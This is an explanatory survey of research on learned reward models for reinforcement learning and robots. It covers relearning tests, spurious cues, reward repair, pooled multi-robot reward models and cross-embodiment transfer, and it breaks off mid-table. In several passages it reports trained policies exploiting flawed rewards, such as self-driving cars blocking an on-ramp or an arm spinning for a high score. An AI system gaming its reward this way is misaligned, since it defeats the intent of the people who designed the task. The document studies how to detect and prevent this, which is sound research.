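A learned reward can fail with a new policy even when the robot, task and environment stay the same. Engineers can test for this by *relearning*, in which they freeze the reward model, train a new, randomly initialized policy on its scores, and measure how well that policy does the real task. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues point out in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) that most research reports only how well the original policy did, which trained alongside the reward model.

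*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used up to 6,800 comparisons per game. The first 500 came before the main training and the other 6,300 during it, using clips of what the policy was doing at the time. If the policy found a way to score well while playing badly, the next comparisons could correct the reward model. The original policy therefore trained on a series of reward models, each with some of the latest mistakes removed. A new policy trains only on the last one, which nobody corrects further. The new policy also starts out playing badly, so it needs sensible scores for behaviour that the original policy gave up long ago.

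McKinney and colleagues argue that if a learned reward can't train a new policy, the method has learned a policy and used the reward only as a training aid. This is no problem for someone who needs just one policy, but it defeats the purpose of learning a reusable intent model.

### When a better policy leaves a worse reward

McKinney and colleagues tested relearning on HalfCheetah, the simulated runner. The true reward depends on forward speed, with a penalty for effort. For each of 2,000 pairs of short clips, a program picked the preferred clip at random, using the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry model gives for the true reward.

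McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, up to a total of 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each, for a total of 50 new policies. More training raised the original policy's true return but lowered the return of the new policies.

McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that the difference comes from the clips used to train the reward model. With 8 million steps of training, nearly all the clips showed good running, whereas with 1 million they ranged from bad to good. A reward model trained mostly on good running may learn to tell good from slightly better, but learn little about how to get from bad to good, which is what a new policy needs first. An experiment could test this hypothesis by keeping the original policy's training fixed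 and changing only the mix of clips.

The effect did not appear everywhere. In a grid world of 100 cells with a single goal, training the original policy for longer did not noticeably harm the new ones, even though the learned reward moved further from the true one by a standard measure of distance. Results were also mixed for *dynamics-aware* rewards, whose training also covers how the environment responds to actions. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), new policies usually did slightly worse than the original for a simulated walker, but sometimes did better for a four-legged robot. New policies did better with these rewards than with ordinary preference-learned ones.

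### Two rooms and five networks

McKinney and colleagues' second experiment shows one cause of failure more clearly. A wall with a narrow gap divides a 400-cell grid into an inside room and an outside room, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The original policies mostly stayed inside, so few clips showed the outside room. With so little data about that room, a reward network could score some outside cell higher than any inside cell.

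The researchers calculated each new policy directly from the frozen reward, so a bad result could not be due to poor policy training. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. When they averaged the scores of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original.

Averaging helps because the networks tend to make different mistakes about cells they have rarely seen. Suppose the best inside cell scores 10, and one network wrongly gives an outside cell 20 while the other four give it 0. The average for the outside cell is 4, so the policy stays inside. The switch to five networks hardly changed the original policies' performance, so an engineer who tested only those policies would have seen no reason to switch.

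McKinney and colleagues caution that their environments and rewards were simple, and that HalfCheetah's true reward is nearly linear in the reward model's inputs. Relearning also fails in Atari games, but possibly for other reasons. Using ensembles and training the original policy for less time may not help in larger systems.

### Cues that work only in training

Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the networks share, and they may share one if the training data contain a misleading cue. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found such cues even though they trained their networks on the true reward, which should be easier than learning from human comparisons.

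In one test, an agent in a grid world earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block and covering it. The learned reward matched the true one on ordinary moves. However, a map of which pixels affected the learned reward suggested that the network had learned to return 1 whenever no goal block was visible. Michaud and colleagues confirmed this by editing the images. The learned reward was close to 1 when they deleted the block, and close to 0 when they added a second block and put the agent on one of the two, leaving the other visible.

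New policies trained on this reward still did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, even in a world with two goals. There, the network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less for everything else, so reaching a goal was still the best option. Michaud and colleagues note that the reward would fail badly if the world contained an object that made the goal blocks disappear. A wrong rule can therefore go unnoticed until a policy can exploit it.

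They also trained reward networks on two Atari games. In Seaquest, the network responded mainly to the on-screen score, which changes as soon as the player earns points. In Breakout, where the score display updates a step late, the network responded to the ball. The table gives the true returns of new policies.

| Game | On-screen score | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward |
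|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

Removing the display made the Seaquest reward much noisier, yet the policy trained on it earned 58% of the score reached with the true reward, up from 41% with the display. It is more worrying that policies trained on the learned rewards reached only about 40% in both games with the display present, as it had been when the networks were trained. This was true even in Breakout, where the learned reward relied on a more sensible cue.

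In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found larger failures with rewards learned from comparisons. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, then trained new policies on the frozen rewards.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of policies trained on it | Success with the true reward |
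|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face. The reward model learned to favor moving the spoon further in that direction, when it should have learned to favor being close to the mouth. As a result, the new policy moved the spoon towards the head and sometimes behind it.

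Tien and colleagues also checked that the failure came from the learned reward and not from the policy's training. In the reaching task, the learned reward gave 45.0 to the policy trained on it, which mostly spun its arm, and 3.4 to the policy trained on the true reward. So training had worked, but the learned reward scored the wrong behaviour higher. Removing inputs that the true reward doesn't use, such as joint angles, greatly improved results in this task, but a designer can do this only if they know in advance which inputs are irrelevant.

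A reward model's average error depends on which behaviour the test data contain, so a low average can hide this kind of problem. If the model is badly wrong about one attempt in a million, its average error is tiny, but a policy can learn to make that attempt every time. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough error guarantees a good policy for any given set of data, but that no single error threshold works for every set.

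### DrS: rewards built for reuse

*DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) designed its reward from the start to train new agents. The reward gives frequent feedback, which robots often need because random movements rarely complete a task. A reward model trained to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the policy's, like AGILE's, has trouble once the policy is good, because the two behaviours become similar. DrS instead trains its reward model to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, which remain different however good the policy gets.

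DrS also divides a task into stages. For opening a cabinet, the robot approaches the handle, pulls the door open, and then lets the door come to rest. A separate classifier for each stage k learns to distinguish attempts that got past that stage from attempts that did not. The reward is

reward(s′) = k + ⅓ tanh(classifierₖ(s′))

where s′ is the state just reached and k is its stage. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, rewards in stage 1 lie between 0.67 and 1.33, and rewards in stage 2 between 1.67 and 2.33. An error in a classifier can mislead the robot within a stage, but it can't make an earlier stage score higher than a later one.

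Mu and colleagues learned rewards with one set of simulated objects, then used them to train new policies from scratch on objects not in that set.

| Task | Objects used to learn the reward | New objects | Result for new policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place | 74 | 1,600 | Comparable to a hand-written reward |
| Turn a faucet | 10 | 50 | Comparable to a hand-written reward |
| Open a cabinet door | 4 | 6 | Better than the other learned rewards, but below the hand-written one |

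Two earlier methods for learning rewards produced no successes. A reward that gave only the stage number had limited success, so the classifiers helped. They also saved work, since the hand-written cabinet reward took more than 100 lines of code, while DrS needed two yes-or-no tests for the stages.

This is strong evidence for reuse with new objects, but the learned part of the reward always relied on the simulator to identify which stage each new agent had reached. When Mu and colleagues reduced pick-and-place to one stage, the learned reward failed to train new policies. With two stages it worked, though more slowly than with three. Outside a simulator, a designer would need sensors or another model to identify the stage, and that model could make mistakes.

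### Repairing a reward that someone wrote

A designer can also start from a hand-written reward and learn only the corrections. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives the example of a traffic simulation whose hand-written reward is the average speed of the vehicles. A policy trained on this reward made self-driving cars block the on-ramp, which kept other vehicles from joining the highway and slowing traffic.

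Their method, called Preference-Based Reward Repair, adds a learned correction to the written reward:

1. A policy trains on the current reward.
2. A person compares its attempts with those of a separate baseline policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers.
3. A network learns a correction that makes the reward agree with the comparisons. The training discourages changes where the written reward already ranked the attempts correctly. Where the ranking was wrong, it favours lowering the score of the worse attempt over raising the score of the better one.
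4. The cycle repeats with the corrected reward.

The researchers tested reward repair on simulated traffic, pandemic lockdowns and insulin dosing, and on a small grid world. With the comparisons available, it matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, in all four. They then froze the repaired rewards for the first three and trained new policies from different random starting points. The new policies were close to optimal in all three.

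With longer training, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but in insulin dosing it got worse once training ran well beyond the number of steps used during the repair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new policy for that same number of steps. This is sensible for a similar policy, but a more capable one might find the remaining errors in the reward sooner.

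The relearning test used three random seeds, and a program supplied all the comparisons. The method also depends on a reasonable first draft of the reward. When the researchers replaced the grid world's written reward with a random network, the repair did not reach near-optimal performance.

### GIFT: translating new situations into old ones

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) keeps the learned reward fixed and changes its input. Suppose a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush, and the robot later has to choose between modelling clay and a toothbrush. A language model first compares the person's demonstrations with ordinary robot movements and describes the intent in words, such as "pack art supplies." In the new scene, it decides which objects matter to that intent, mapping the clay to the paintbrush and treating the toothbrush as a distraction. The original reward then scores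 the translated scene.

Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, using 250 pairs of trajectories per scene. They measured how often the reward was higher for the trajectory the person would prefer. Compared with the next-best method, GIFT did 20% better at packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer, and 7% better at placing a mug and sweeping up a spill. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by the wording of their descriptions, or with a language model given no stated intent. On a real robot arm, GIFT also favoured the right object from sets of four.

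GIFT addresses misleading cues directly, but it has not been evaluated with a relearning test. Its reward was only used to rank existing trajectories, so no policy was trained to maximise it and possibly exploit its errors. The inferred intent can also be wrong. A demonstration with a paintbrush fits both "set aside painting supplies" and "pack art supplies", but only the second covers the clay. Several rewards can fit the same behaviour in a similar way. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may choose too broad or too narrow a description, and that GIFT does not yet abstain when the intent is uncertain. Their experiments also assumed that the robot had a correct description of each object.

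### What a fair test has to include

Relearning takes a lot of resources, so some researchers use a less demanding test. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) compares how a learned reward and the true one rank a large, varied set of trajectories, because training policies in its environments would take too many resources. This test can expose a bad reward, but it can't show that a reward is safe to train on. Tien and colleagues' rewards ranked 93% to 98% of new pairs correctly and still produced policies that failed. The most important trajectories are those a policy discovers while training to raise its score, which don't exist beforehand.

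For a fair test, an engineer should therefore train new policies from scratch on a frozen reward, without new labels, and train a second group on the true reward with the same algorithm and number of steps. If both groups do badly, the task may be hard to learn. If only the first group does badly, the engineer can repeat Tien and colleagues' check and see which group's behaviour the learned reward scores higher.

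One successful run is not enough to show that a reward can train new policies, because luck affects both the reward and the policy. McKinney and colleagues' design can separate the two effects by using several rewards and training several new policies on each. Results should include the worst runs as well as the average. In an experiment with a frozen reward model in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), one policy's predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed. Only one seed was affected, so the average hardly changed. Some runs should also continue past the original length of training, since the fault in the insulin reward appeared only after that point.

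Success rates can hide failures too. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an existing robot policy to open a particular drawer, using scores from the reward model Robometer. Its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which could be chance. A test that counted only successes would have missed most of the difference between the two training signals.

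Some of the new policies should also learn differently from the original. McKinney and colleagues want a reusable reward so that people can switch to a more powerful learning algorithm or a different network design. But their HalfCheetah experiment used the same algorithm for the original and new policies, as did the tests of DrS and reward repair.

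## Pooling data from many robots to train one reward model

A robot policy outputs motor commands, so a one-armed robot's recordings can't train a policy for a two-armed one until someone converts the commands into a common form. A reward model that scores video against a written instruction avoids this problem because it doesn't use motor commands. If both robots put a mug in the sink, both videos can train the same model, and so can a video of a person doing it.

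Pooling data from many robots matters because a single lab's recordings tend to show the same room and the same few tasks. Public collections are far more varied. The largest, Open X-Embodiment, combines about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot.

Pooling data from many robots requires a common scale, because comparisons within each robot's data don't determine how one robot's scores relate to another's. Two reward models from early 2026 provide one. RoboReward scores every robot against the same written rubric, and Robometer sets progress to 100% at the end of every successful demonstration.

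A harder problem is that nearly all public robot recordings show success, because researchers collected them for policies to imitate. A reward model trained only on these recordings could fit its data almost perfectly by rating everything a success.

### RoboReward: turning successes into failures

Lee and colleagues drew RoboReward's data from two sources. Open X-Embodiment supplied successful demonstrations, with at most 1,200 from each member dataset because many are repetitive. RoboArena supplied trials of robot policies, including many real failures, each with a human progress score from 0 to 100. All the RoboArena trials used the same platform, built around a Franka arm.

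RoboReward gives each complete attempt a score from 1 to 5, based on how the scene looks at the end.

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the task has changed |
| 2 | There is a small change towards the goal, but not enough |
| 3 | There is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are missing |
| 4 | One minor requirement is missing |
| 5 | The scene meets every requirement |

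Lee and colleagues chose this scale after testing alternatives in simulation. Policies trained on learned progress scores did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's own record of success, while policies trained on a learned success-or-failure reward did much worse. Five levels worked as well as a continuous scale, and people find them easier to apply consistently.

Every Open X-Embodiment demonstration starts with a score of 5. Lee and colleagues then made lower-scoring examples from the same videos:

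1. *Relabelling* keeps the video and changes the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial progress if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and no success if it was to clean the pot. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, describes the video and plans an instruction to match each score from 1 to 4. A smaller language model writes the instructions.
2. *Clipping* keeps the instruction and cuts the video short. If the video stops while the mug is halfway to the sink, the attempt gets a lower score.
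3. GPT-5 mini checks each new example and discards it if the instruction doesn't fit the video or the score doesn't fit the rubric.

Lee and colleagues trained their two models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the resulting 45,072 examples. Their benchmark used tasks whose descriptions did not appear in training, and a person checked every score.

The measure of accuracy was mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's score and the correct one. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest error of the 22 models tested, at 0.665, and the highest was 1.607. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.691, but it may have had an advantage because it helped create the examples and the people checking them could see its reasoning.

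Before training on the pooled data, the larger RoboReward model had an error of 0.892. Training lowered its error on 19 of the benchmark's 23 parts and raised it on three. On one of those three, in which a pair of robot arms handles a towel, the error rose from 1.09 to 1.39. The pool contained only 161 examples from that robot, but a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, since the error for another robot with 97 examples fell from 1.42 to 0.49. All the robots in the benchmark also appear in the training data, so the benchmark tests the model on new tasks but not on new robots.

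Lee and colleagues also trained the smaller model with some of the data removed.

| Training data | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No clipped videos or relabelled instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on made-up failures reduced the overall error by about 40%, but it made almost no difference on RoboArena, where the failures are real. In the rest of the benchmark, the failures come from relabelling and clipping, the same methods that produced the training examples. The experiment therefore shows that the model learned to recognize made-up failures on many robots, but not whether it got better at recognizing real failures on those robots, because the only real failures in the benchmark come from one platform.

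The correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's success has a similar limitation. Lee and colleagues got reward models of varying accuracy by saving one model at several stages of training on simulator data and adding the untrained version. The correlation is evidence that accuracy helps, but not that a more varied pool would. Accuracy isn't always enough either, since Tien and colleagues found rewards that were accurate but useless.

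The real-robot test used a WidowX arm and two tasks that were new to the reward model. The starting policy had learned from recordings of the same type of arm. Lee and colleagues trained it further by reinforcement learning for 6,000 steps with each source of reward, then ran 20 trials per task.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
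| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

These are large improvements, although with 20 trials the gap between 80% and 90% is only two attempts. Some of Gemini's errors were basic. It gave a score of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer shut, 2 to one that opened it, and 5 to one that ended with the monkey still in the air above the towel. When prompted for a description of the shut-drawer video, it described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling.

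RoboReward's pool included 3,826 training examples from WidowX arms. The test therefore shows that a pooled reward model can train a policy for a robot in the pool, but not that the other robots' recordings helped. Training a second reward model on the WidowX recordings alone and comparing the resulting policies could show whether they did.

### Robometer: learning from failures that nobody scored

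*Robometer* uses a much larger pool of 1,059,370 videos with instructions, covering 21 types of robot.

| Type of data | Videos | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly successful demonstrations | 846,139 | 80% |
| Successes and failures | 140,299 | 13% |
| People and robots doing similar tasks | 35,902 | 3% |
| People only | 37,030 | 3% |

There are fewer separate attempts than videos, because one attempt can count several times if several cameras filmed it or the dataset divides it into steps. In one case, 34,098 long recordings became 216,911 videos. Nearly three-quarters of the videos in the row for successes and failures come from simulators.

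Robometer's training assumes that progress rises steadily during a successful demonstration, so frame t of T has a progress of t/T. This assumption doesn't work for failures. A robot that carries a mug to the sink and then drops it on the floor makes progress and loses it again, and someone would have to score every frame to record that. However, it takes no extra labelling to know that a successful attempt is better than a failed one at the same task.

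Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, note that a policy can't usually train on comparisons until something converts them into a score. Robometer handles this by training one network both to compare and to score. The network takes an instruction and two videos of eight frames each, and training minimizes

loss = preference loss + progress loss + success loss

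- The preference loss is the usual one for comparisons, based on the probability that the network gives to the correct choice.
- The progress loss applies to each frame of the first video. The network divides progress into ten levels and gives a probability for each. The loss is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the target t/T, averaged over the frames.
- The success loss penalizes wrong predictions of whether the task is complete in each frame, with extra weight on whichever answer is rarer.

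If the first video shows a failure that nobody scored, training skips the progress loss but still uses the preference loss. All three losses adjust the same network, so comparisons can also improve its progress scores. Once trained, the network can score an attempt from a single video.

Training uses three types of comparison. Some pair a success with a failure at the same task. Others pair videos of two different tasks, only one of which matches the instruction. The rest pair a demonstration with a version that runs partly or wholly backwards, to imitate a robot undoing its own work. Half of the different-task pairs combine videos from two datasets, so they often compare different robots. These pairs do little to make scores comparable across robots, because the network can get them right by recognizing which task matches the instruction, without judging how well either robot performed.

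Comparisons also help when datasets are inconsistent. Operators often keep recording after the task is done, which makes the progress label t/T wrong. Robometer estimates when the task usually ended from a manual review of ten videos per source, and uses the most inconsistent sources only for comparisons.

They tested the model on new recordings from six scenes at three institutions. *Tracking* is the correlation between score and time in successful videos. *Ranking* measures how well the final scores order failed, partly successful and successful attempts, from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the correct one.

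| Model | Training data | Tracking | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | RoboReward's | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer | RoboReward's | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer without comparisons | Robometer's, no failures | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Robometer | Robometer's, no failures | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Robometer | Robometer's, all | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Tracking progress is a weak test because a model can do well by steadily raising its score during any video. Without comparisons, Robometer tracked progress almost perfectly but was poor at separating good attempts from bad ones. The method of comparison also matters. A version that scored each video separately and compared the scores with the Bradley-Terry formula had a ranking score of only 0.33, perhaps because it could not process both videos together.

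The team then used the scores to train policies with reinforcement learning. On a Franka arm in a cluttered scene, training with Robometer raised the success rate for moving a bowl from 20% to 85% in about 45 minutes of robot time. RoboReward reached 55%. On a two-step task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward brought no improvement.

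In the bowl task, RoboReward reported success correctly 6 times and wrongly 45 times, often because the robot had moved the wrong object. Robometer reported success 18 times, always correctly, although *CriticHack* later found that training on Robometer's scores could increase wrong-drawer failures. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward because its developers designed it to score finished attempts, whereas this test used it to score attempts still in progress and determine when to end them.

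Two further experiments used robots that were not in Robometer's pool. On an SO-101 arm, policies trained on a fixed set of good and bad recordings succeeded on average 2.4 times as often with Robometer's scores as with the best alternative. On a two-armed Trossen robot, policies trained to imitate recordings selected by Robometer succeeded 4.5 times as often as those trained on the best alternative's selection. These results are encouraging, but neither experiment let policies try new behaviour during training, which could have exposed mistakes in the scores.

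### Separating the number of robots from everything else

Neither Lee and colleagues nor *Robometer* reports an experiment that varies the number of robot types while keeping the amount of data fixed. Robometer's pool has more robots than RoboReward's, but it also has more recordings, scenes, camera angles and failures, and any of these could explain its better results.

Robometer's results suggest that failures were especially important. With the failures removed, its pool was still about 20 times the size of RoboReward's, but the resulting model ranked attempts no better (0.54 against 0.55). Adding the failures back raised the score to 0.64. RoboReward's dataset includes both real and made-up failures, but the comparison is only rough because the two datasets differ in many other ways.

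The results for individual robots also show little evidence that training on data from more robots helps the reward model with robot bodies it wasn't trained on. The table compares Robometer's ranking scores after training on each dataset.

| Robot tested | In Robometer's pool? | Trained on RoboReward's data | Trained on Robometer's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka, first lab | Yes | 0.58 | 0.63 |
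| Franka, second lab | Yes | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| xArm | Yes | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Koch, two-armed | No | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Trossen, two-armed | No | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| SO-101 | No | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The larger pool helped in all three tests on robots whose data it included, but in only one of the three tests on other robots. Four of the six test sets have fewer than 40 recordings, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Independent tests on new robot bodies would be stronger evidence.

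Variety of scenes may matter more than variety of bodies. Robometer reports that training only on Epic-Kitchens, a collection of videos of people in kitchens, helped a model score robots, while training only on EgoDex, another collection of human videos, did not. The paper suggests that the varied, cluttered backgrounds in Epic-Kitchens may explain the difference.

Some of the ability to generalize also comes from data unrelated to robots. Robometer starts from a VLM already trained on a huge number of images and texts. A smaller network trained on the same million videos without this starting point had a ranking score of 0.01, which is no better than chance.

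Pooling varied data does not guarantee a large improvement. *Large Reward Models* trained a model on 24 sources: 20 real-robot datasets, two collections of human videos and two simulators. The model's progress estimates fell within 0.2 of the target 51% of the time, up from 42% before training, and matched it exactly 13.9% of the time, up from 13.1%. The targets came from the order of frames in successful or demonstration videos, so the model had little chance to learn what failure looks like.

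A cleaner experiment would train three reward models on videos from one, five and twenty types of robot, with the same number of videos and the same proportion of failures in each training set. Researchers could then test each model on real failures by a robot that was not in any of the training sets.

### The case for more bad behaviour

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that reward models for robots need far more recordings of failed, clumsy and dangerous behaviour. They used RoboArena recordings to test how often three leading models agreed with human evaluators about which of two attempts was better. ReWiND trains on demonstrations and copies altered to imitate failure, GVL prompts GPT-5 to score video frames, and Robo-Dopamine is a VLM trained to estimate progress.

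| Task | Agreement with people (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing an object | 72–77% |
| Turning an object or pouring | Low to mid 60s |
| Using a tool | 52–62% |

The models tended to reward visible progress even when the robot did something people would reject. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept raising their scores. In another, GVL and ReWiND kept raising their scores while a robot spilled nuts outside the plate.

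Tian and colleagues added examples of failure to GVL's prompt to test whether they would help. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, such as picking and pushing, but not on the hardest ones. Adding a score for each moment of the failure improved accuracy by about 10% even for pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the results show that it helps to know how a particular task goes wrong, but not that retraining on a large pool of failures would help with new tasks.

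Tian and colleagues argue that internet videos of accidents, which VLMs have already seen in large numbers, don't teach a model which robot behaviour people would mark down. The cameras' inability to detect force or touch doesn't fully explain why models miss these failures, since people can often spot them without that information. Having reward models report their uncertainty wouldn't remove the need to collect more failures, because a designer needs examples of failure to measure how often a model mistakes failure for success.

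Written rules, such as one requiring the lid to stay at least 5 centimetres from the bowl, are another option and would be easier to debug. But Tian and colleagues note that such rules have been hard to extend to everything that can happen in an ordinary home, and suggest using them alongside learned rewards.

RoboReward and Robometer were not among the models tested, and both already train on failures. But many of those failures are made up or simulated, and Tian and colleagues think synthetic failures should supplement real ones, not replace them. RoboReward's results on RoboArena support this, since thousands of made-up failures did not improve its scores there.

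Deliberately producing real failures takes time and can damage the robot. But robots already fail often during ordinary testing, and Tian and colleagues urge labs to keep and share recordings of these failures instead of discarding them. Robometer's method would make the recordings easier to use, because a lab would only need to note that an attempt failed. However, an operator who checked only where the lid ended up would still label the video of it hitting the bowl as a success.

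## Whether robot reward models carry over to a new body

A reward model trained on many robots will eventually have to score a robot absent from its training data. If the model scores video, a new body can change the dynamics, the look of the scene, and the best way to do the task.

New dynamics should be the easiest change to handle, because a video-based reward model never receives motor commands and a new policy can learn the right movements by trial and error. Changes in appearance are harder, because a different arm fills part of the picture and the cameras may be in different places. A model can learn to ignore the arm if its training data show several, but it isn't guaranteed to.

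The best way to do a task is probably the hardest thing to carry over to a new body. For example, a progress score must still rise when a one-armed robot puts the mug down to clear the sink.

The goal could also depend on the robot's body. For example, a robot whose gripper isn't waterproof should perhaps stay out of a full sink. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) lists rewards among the things that embodiment can affect, but experiments on transfer generally assume that the goal stays the same.

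### XIRL: matching moments across bodies

*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) was an early demonstration that a reward learned from video can train a body that did not appear in the videos. One example is putting five pens into a cup. A human hand can scoop up all five, but a two-fingered gripper may have to move them one at a time, so frame 50 of the hand's video need not show the same stage of the task as frame 50 of the gripper's.

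XIRL learns which moments match through *temporal cycle-consistency*. A network turns each video frame into a point in a learned space, and training compares pairs of videos:

1. Pick frame t from the first video.
2. Find its match in the second video, which is a weighted average of that video's points. A point at distance d from frame t has a weight proportional to exp(−d²), so the nearest points count most.
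3. Go back from the match to the first video in the same way, and calculate the expected frame number μ.
4. Adjust the network to reduce (μ − t)².

Suppose frame 30 shows the one-armed robot lifting the mug. If matching that frame to the two-armed robot's video and back leads to frame 36, the loss is the squared difference, 6² = 36. Returning to frame 30 would give a loss of 0. The arm's shape does little to reduce the loss because it stays much the same throughout a video. The network does better by encoding whatever changes in the same order in both videos, such as the position of the mug. Nobody has to label the frames or identify the robots.

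The reward is then the negative squared distance to the goal in the learned space:

reward(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

Here φ(s) is the point for the current frame, g is the average of the points for the last frames of all the demonstrations, and κ keeps the rewards in a convenient range. The reward rises towards zero as the scene looks more like a finished task.

Zakka and colleagues tested this in a two-dimensional simulation where an agent sweeps three blocks into a zone. They used four agents, three of which were sticks of different lengths and the fourth a disc with two gripping arms. The long stick could sweep up all the blocks at once and needed 48 steps on average, while the gripper needed 111. For each agent, the researchers trained the network on 1,000 demonstrations from each of the other three, froze it, and trained new policies for the agent they had left out.

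This is a relearning test in which the body also changes. Over five training runs per agent, the unseen agents learned faster with XIRL's reward than with the other learned rewards. They also learned at least as fast as with the true reward, which was the fraction of blocks in the zone. This second result is not very surprising, because the true reward doesn't change until a block enters the zone, whereas XIRL's reward gives feedback along the way.

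The result is impressive because the agents differed in strategy as well as shape. However, the world was flat, the camera looked straight down, and every demonstration succeeded. Zakka and colleagues also learned a reward from real videos of people and used it to train a simulated robot arm faster, but they did not train a policy on a real robot.

### Failed demonstrations and unfamiliar scenes

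Later work found two conditions under which XIRL stops working well, and neither is a new body. The first is a mixture of good and bad demonstrations. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, 2024) used the same sweeping task, with 200 training videos per agent and the medium stick left out of the training videos. When all the videos showed success, XIRL's reward trained the medium stick better than the true reward did. When the videos ranged from failure to success, the policy trained on XIRL's reward couldn't get a single block close to the zone.

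Cycle-consistency assumes that both videos pass through the same stages. If one video shows a failed attempt, the method may still match its last frame with the last frame of a successful one. Mattson and colleagues gave XIRL correct pictures of the goal, but its reward still rose sharply at the end of a failed attempt.

They then added human-style feedback supplied by a program. One method learned a reward from 5,000 comparisons, including some between different bodies, which help put all the bodies on a common scale. Another sorted the videos into 18 groups by quality and matched frames only within each group. Both trained the medium stick much better than XIRL did with the mixed videos, but not as well as XIRL did with only the successful ones. The policies trained on comparisons tended to push as many blocks as they could in a single push and leave the rest.

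The second condition is a change in how the scene looks. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (Kumar, Zamora and colleagues, 2022) varied the blocks' colours, shapes and sizes as well as the agent's body. With XIRL's reward, the gripper succeeded 35% of the time and the long stick 56%. With the paper's own method, GraphIRL, they reached 58% and 99%. GraphIRL uses the same cycle-consistency training, but its network receives only the objects' positions and the distances between them, not their colours or textures. When only the body changed, the two methods did about equally well.

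Kumar and colleagues also learned rewards from videos of people, trained policies on them in simulation, and ran the policies on a real robot arm. The table shows success over 15 trials per task.

| Task | XIRL | GraphIRL | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a mark | 26% | 86% | 93% |
| Pushing a cube | 27% | 60% | 47% |
| Putting a peg in a box | 6% | 53% | 60% |

This is good evidence that a reward based on object positions can transfer from a human hand to a robot arm. But during training, the simulator supplied the exact positions. A robot learning in a real kitchen would have to estimate the mug's position from camera images, and errors in that estimate would cause errors in the reward.

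### From other robots' videos to a new arm

XIRL and GraphIRL need a separate model for each task. *Video-Language Critic* takes the task as a written instruction instead, so one model can cover many tasks. It learns to give a video a higher score with its own caption than with captions from other videos. A second part of the loss penalizes any drop in the score S during a successful attempt:

penalty = max(0, S(first t frames) − S(first t + 1 frames))

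The researchers trained the model on 698,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of real-robot data, then used the model to train a simulated Sawyer arm on 25 tasks. Only 0.33% of the training recordings showed a Sawyer. The policies received a weighted sum of the model's score and a true signal of task completion. The table lists their success rates at the point in training where a policy trained with a hand-written reward had solved each task.

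| Reward | 12 easier tasks | 13 harder tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion signal only | 53% | 62% | 58% |
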